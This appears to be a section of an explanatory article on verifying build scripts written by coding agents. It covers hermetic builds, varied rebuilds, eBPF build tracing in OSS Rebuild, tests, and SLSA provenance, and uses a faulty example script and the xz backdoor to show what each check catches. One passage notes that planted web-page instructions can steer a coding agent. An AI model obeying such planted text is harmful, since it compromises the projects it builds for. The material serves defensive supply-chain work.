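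### Building with the network off

A hermetic build of the `tally` script would stop three times. First `apt-get` fails because there is no network, so the agent has to declare a particular compiler. Then `curl` fails, and the agent has to supply the word list with its hash. Finally the compiler can't find `config.h`, and the agent has to copy it into the project.

That removes three of the six faults but causes a few builds to fail. The other three remain because `-DNO_GZIP` needs nothing from outside the sandbox, `nproc` can still count the machine's cores, and the `@v4` step runs before the build starts. The sandbox also allows a malicious download if the script declares its hash.

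A sandbox can also fail to isolate a build step. Bazel, a build tool that Google released in 2015, runs each step in a sandbox made of links to the real source files. In *What's wrong with Bazel in 2025*, Eagle complains that JavaScript tools follow these links out of the sandbox, which makes them non-hermetic, and they "frequently produce wrong results". A project can test its sandbox by adding a step that tries to read an undeclared file and checking that the read fails.

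### What a hermetic build costs

The usual objection to hermetic builds is that they take too much work to maintain, and some organisations have given them up. Alfadel and McIntosh (2024), in *The Classics Never Go Out of Style*, searched 35,102 active projects and found 542 that had adopted Bazel. Of these, 61 (11.2%) had abandoned it, after a median of 638 days. Inexperience can't explain all of these cases, because 20 of the 61 projects belonged to prominent organisations, including Google, Microsoft and Meta.

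Alfadel and McIntosh also read 212 records of the decisions to leave. The reasons included complex build files, poor integration with other platforms, difficulty bringing in new contributors, and the example of related projects that had already left. Projects written mainly in Go left most often, at 19.4%, and Go has its own, simpler build tool.

These figures only partly support the objection. Nearly nine in ten adopters still used Bazel at the time of the study, although some may have left since. Bazel also does much more than isolate builds, so a team can leave it for reasons unrelated to isolation.

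Leaving Bazel also has a downside, since builds can become slower. Ranjan, Alfadel and colleagues (2025), in *The Cost of Downgrading Build Systems*, studied Kubernetes, a large system for running containers on many machines. Its developers maintained build files for both Bazel and Go's own tool for four years before dropping Bazel in 2021, so the researchers could build the same 81 versions with each. Full builds took 23% to 39% less time with Bazel. *Incremental* builds, which redo only the parts affected by a change, took up to 75% less.

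Ranjan and colleagues estimate that cheaper machine time cut the cost of Bazel's incremental builds by up to 76%. However, Bazel used far more memory, 81% to 351% more in full builds. In four other projects that had stopped using Bazel, its time advantage was smaller and it still used more memory.

In the same study, full and incremental builds of the same version always produced identical files with Bazel. With Go's tool, they did so for about 94% of versions, and the rest differed only in details such as timestamps and directory names. Two settings removed those differences, so a project can get much of this repeatability without Bazel.

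Monis and colleagues reply to the objection about maintenance by proposing that agents do it. They cite a 2024 survey in which people who didn't regularly use Nix named its difficulty, documentation and language among the main obstacles. Their agent, Vibenix, got most packages to build, whether it wrote new definitions or repaired old ones.

The reply is fairly convincing about the labour of writing and repairing build files, but weaker about the other burdens. Many of the packages that Vibenix built did not work, so people would have to use some of the saved time for checking. Agents also do little about the extra memory or about contributors who would rather use familiar tools. And if nobody on the team can read a build file, people can't review it well, even if an agent can repair it.

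### Rebuilding under changed conditions

A sandbox lets the build script see the number of cores, but changing that number for the rebuild makes its effect on the output easy to catch. If the first build runs on eight cores and the second on four, the two copies of `tally` contain different numbers, so their hashes differ.

The program reprotest can vary 14 such conditions, according to Arch Linux's copy of its manual. Four of them are particularly useful for an agent's script:

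| Condition | What a change can reveal |
|---|---|
| Directory | a script that works in only one place, or a path inside the artefact |
| Clock | an embedded date |
| Locale (language settings) | an order of files that depends on the alphabet in use |
| Number of cores | a number copied from the machine, or a result that depends on which parallel step ends first |

The locale matters because it affects sorting. Many English locales sort `a`, `B`, `c` in that order, while the plain `C` locale puts capitals first and gives `B`, `a`, `c`. If a script passes its files to the linker in sorted order, the artefact can change with the user's locale. Debian's *changelog 0.7.30* records that reprotest now always shifts the clock by 398 days instead of a random interval. That is a little over 13 months, so both the year and the month always change.

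A mismatch after changing everything at once doesn't identify the cause. According to Debian's wiki, reprotest can then run more builds with different variations to find it. If only one of the 14 conditions is responsible, halving the list each time takes about four more builds, because 2⁴ = 16, while trying them one by one could take 14. For a program that takes half an hour to build, halving would take about two hours and trying them one by one could take seven.

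Cascadian (2020), in *Cloning reproducible-builds environment*, calls the search "very build intensive". At the time, reprotest also gave up if a build failed under the new conditions rather than finishing with a different artefact. Scripts with hardcoded paths often fail this way, so a tester may have to change the conditions by hand.

Varied rebuilds on one machine would normally miss every fault in `tally` except the copied number of cores. Reproducible Builds says projects can usually treat the compiler and the listed dependencies as constants. This is reasonable for a tampering check, but it hides a script's failure to pin their versions.

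Some conditions are also hard to vary on one machine. Reproducible Builds' *What's in a build environment?* warns that containers and virtual machines can hide optimisations tied to the type of processor. An agent might add the option `-march=native`, which lets the compiler use every feature of the processor it runs on. Two builds on that machine would match, but the program could crash on an older processor.

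### Watching what the build does

A project can also record what happens while the script runs. At FOSDEM 2026, a conference for open-source developers, Suozzo described this as adding verification by observation to verification by repetition. Google's OSS Rebuild project turned to this kind of recording after the xz attack.

The build runs in an untrusted sandbox. All its network traffic passes through a proxy that decrypts each request and records every file the build downloads. If the build starts its own containers, the system modifies them to use the proxy too. A monitor also records which processes start and which files they read and write, using eBPF, a Linux feature for running small programs inside the kernel.

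A separate program turns these events into a graph that connects each process to the processes it started and the files it used. An analyst can then follow a file from the download to the artefact. According to Suozzo, a compressed graph takes up megabytes, while the raw record might take up gigabytes.

The download record is more reliable than a list of dependencies, which the talk calls a "convenient fiction" at best. In one example, a project appeared to specify one version of a package but received 0.8.8, a different minor version. In another, installing an npm package also triggered a download from GitHub. A script chose the file based on the machine it ran on, and there was no guarantee that the address would keep returning the same file. An attestation for the npm package would not cover that file.

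For `tally`, a simplified comparison between the traces of the old build and the new one might look like this, with a plus for events that are new and a minus for those that have disappeared:

```
+ apt-get  downloads  gcc from deb.debian.org
+ curl     downloads  https://example.org/stopwords.h
+ sh       starts     nproc
+ gcc      reads      /opt/shared/config.h
- gcc      reads      /usr/include/zlib.h
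- ld       reads      libz.so
```

The trace shows the hardcoded path even in the original container, where rebuilds always match. Unlike the sandbox and the varied rebuilds, it also gives a clue to the missing feature by showing that the build no longer accesses zlib.

Comparing a new version's trace with the previous one is practical because builds usually change little between releases. Suozzo showed one of the more complex changes the team had found among Debian packages, and most of the differences were file paths and version numbers.

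The build of the malicious xz release would have stood out in two ways. It read three of the project's test files, although the tests were switched off and builds of earlier versions had read none. It also broke a simple rule that only compilers should produce object files, the pieces of machine code that a linker combines into a program. One object file came from `head`, a command that normally prints the beginning of a text.

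Suozzo concedes that these signs are obvious partly because of hindsight. The rule about object files is still a good one, because a project can adopt it without knowing what an attacker will try. But the trace has to come from a build that triggers the attack. A trace of anything other than a Debian or RPM package build would not have contained the suspicious object file. An attacker who knows the rule can also disguise the malicious code as source code and let the compiler translate it.

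Traces also help with ordinary mismatches. If two runs of a build produce different programs, comparing their traces may show that the linker received its files in a different order, which is closer to the cause than a difference in the finished programs. The team also looks for warning signs, such as a process that reads the processor's details.

The method works less well for the many builds that run tests. A test can start a whole browser, which fills the graph with events and makes changes between versions hard to interpret. npm makes this worse because it doesn't separate testing tools from build tools. Suozzo asks developers to keep tests out of the build, and credits Debian with a recent push to make packages respect the setting that turns tests off.

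The monitor also records little of what happens inside interpreters, which are programs that run other programs' code directly. For Python and the Java virtual machine, it records which files they open but not which part of a script opened them or why. The team could follow shell commands in the xz build only because it had added a hook for the bash shell. Gradle runs on the Java virtual machine and many Python projects build with Python scripts, so this limit affects much of what agents write.

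Observation also needs special infrastructure and someone to judge the results. Asked about this after the talk, Suozzo said that objectionable behaviour is hard to distinguish from harmful behaviour at a large scale, and that the team had found plenty of the former. A project that an agent has written from scratch has no earlier trace to compare with. If the program exists elsewhere, the trace of a known good build could serve as a model, and Suozzo suggests using such "golden" graphs to guide people who package software for a new system.

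### Tests and reviewers

A trace can hint that `tally` has lost a feature, but running the program shows whether it has. The agent's own test used only plain text, so it could not reveal the missing feature. A tester who works from the user's instructions and the program's manual would probably also try a compressed file, which `tally` would reject.

The tester can be a person or another model, provided it has not seen the agent's script or tests. Somebody must also confirm that the tests ran, since some of the maintainers' checks on Vibenix's packages apparently did not run. Good tests take time to write, and they cover only the behaviour that somebody thought of. Testing whether xz compressed files correctly would not have revealed the attack, because it did so throughout.

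It is best to run the tests on the finished artefact in a separate step, because this keeps test activity out of the build trace and lets the build run without the test files. If xz's test files had been absent during the build, the attacker's script would have had no machine code to extract.

By this point a human reviewer can concentrate on what the automatic checks can't judge, such as whether `example.org` is the right source for a list of common words, or whether anyone agreed to drop compressed files. Reading every entry in the lock file, which may have thousands of lines, is less useful than searching it for new package names, downloads from outside the usual registry, and hashes that changed while the version stayed the same.

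Of these checks, review takes the most effort per pull request and is the least consistent, since maintainers merge many agent-written changes without comment. A list of six specific findings makes the reviewer's task easier, but the reviewer may then look at nothing else.

### What provenance records about the script

SLSA, now at version 1.2, is the main standard for signed provenance attestations, which might seem to make some of these checks unnecessary. Its build track has three levels. The first requires a record of how the package was built, the second requires a hosted build service to sign that record, and the third requires the service to prevent builds from interfering with one another or accessing the signing key.

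None of this concerns the quality of the script. At its third and highest level, SLSA sets "no sub-requirements on the build itself" and does not require the service to prevent "a risky or insecure build". The pull request for `tally` could therefore earn the top level with all six faults. OSS Rebuild's attestations also meet that level, as Suozzo announced in 2025, but they offer more in practice because the project issues them only after a match.

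The attestation must identify the build service and the parameters that started the build, typically the repository and the version of the source. It can also list everything the build downloaded, but SLSA requires only "best effort" for that list, so the word list from `example.org` may be missing. An early draft of SLSA had a fourth level that covered pinned dependencies, hermetic builds and reproducible builds. The current version mentions these only as possible future requirements.

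The standard build record also has no field for who or what wrote the script. A build service may add its own fields, but software that doesn't recognise them must ignore them. SLSA's *current activities* lists drafts for recording the state of the build machine and the arrival of dependencies, but neither is about authorship.

SLSA's source track, which version 1.2 introduced, comes closer. From its second level on, the hosting site must record who made each change. But SLSA leaves the format to the site, and the record identifies an account. If the agent has its own account, users can see that software made the change. If a developer submits the agent's work under a personal account, the record shows only the developer. In either case, SLSA doesn't require the record to include the model, its version or the request.

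Who submits an agent's script matters at SLSA's fourth source level, where two trusted persons, defined as humans, must agree to every change. If a developer submits the script, the developer counts as one of the two and only one more person must review it. Two people must review the same script if the agent submits it from its own account, which gives projects a reason to hide the agent's role.

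Projects can exempt a "trusted robot" from this review. SLSA gives the update bot Dependabot as an example and requires that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent probably does not qualify, because even if its code is well protected, a stranger can influence its behaviour by planting instructions in a web page that it reads.

Recording a script's author would let a project demand stricter checks for agents' scripts, though it would not make a script correct. If a model turned out to repeat a certain fault, the record would also help people find the other scripts that model had written.

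### Which check finds which fault

The table below applies the checks to the faults in `tally` and to several others. The answers follow from how each check works and are not measured rates. "Text check" means a scanner or YUL, and "varied rebuild" means two builds on the same day and the same machine. "Maybe" means the result depends on the rules, the earlier trace, the choice of tests or the reviewer's attention.

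| Fault | Text check | Hermetic build | Varied rebuild | Build trace | Independent tests | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File at a hardcoded path | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Maybe |
| Download without a hash | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No | Maybe |
| Unpinned dependency | Maybe | Yes | No | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Pinned but outdated dependency | Maybe | No | No | Maybe | No | Maybe |
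| Number of cores in the artefact | Maybe | No | Yes | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Missing feature | No | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Finished program downloaded instead of compiled | Maybe | Maybe | No | Yes | No | Maybe |
| Password in the script | Yes | No | No | No | No | Maybe |
| Malicious download with a matching hash | No | No | No | Maybe | Maybe | Maybe |
| Hidden step like the one in xz | No | No | No | Maybe | No | Maybe |
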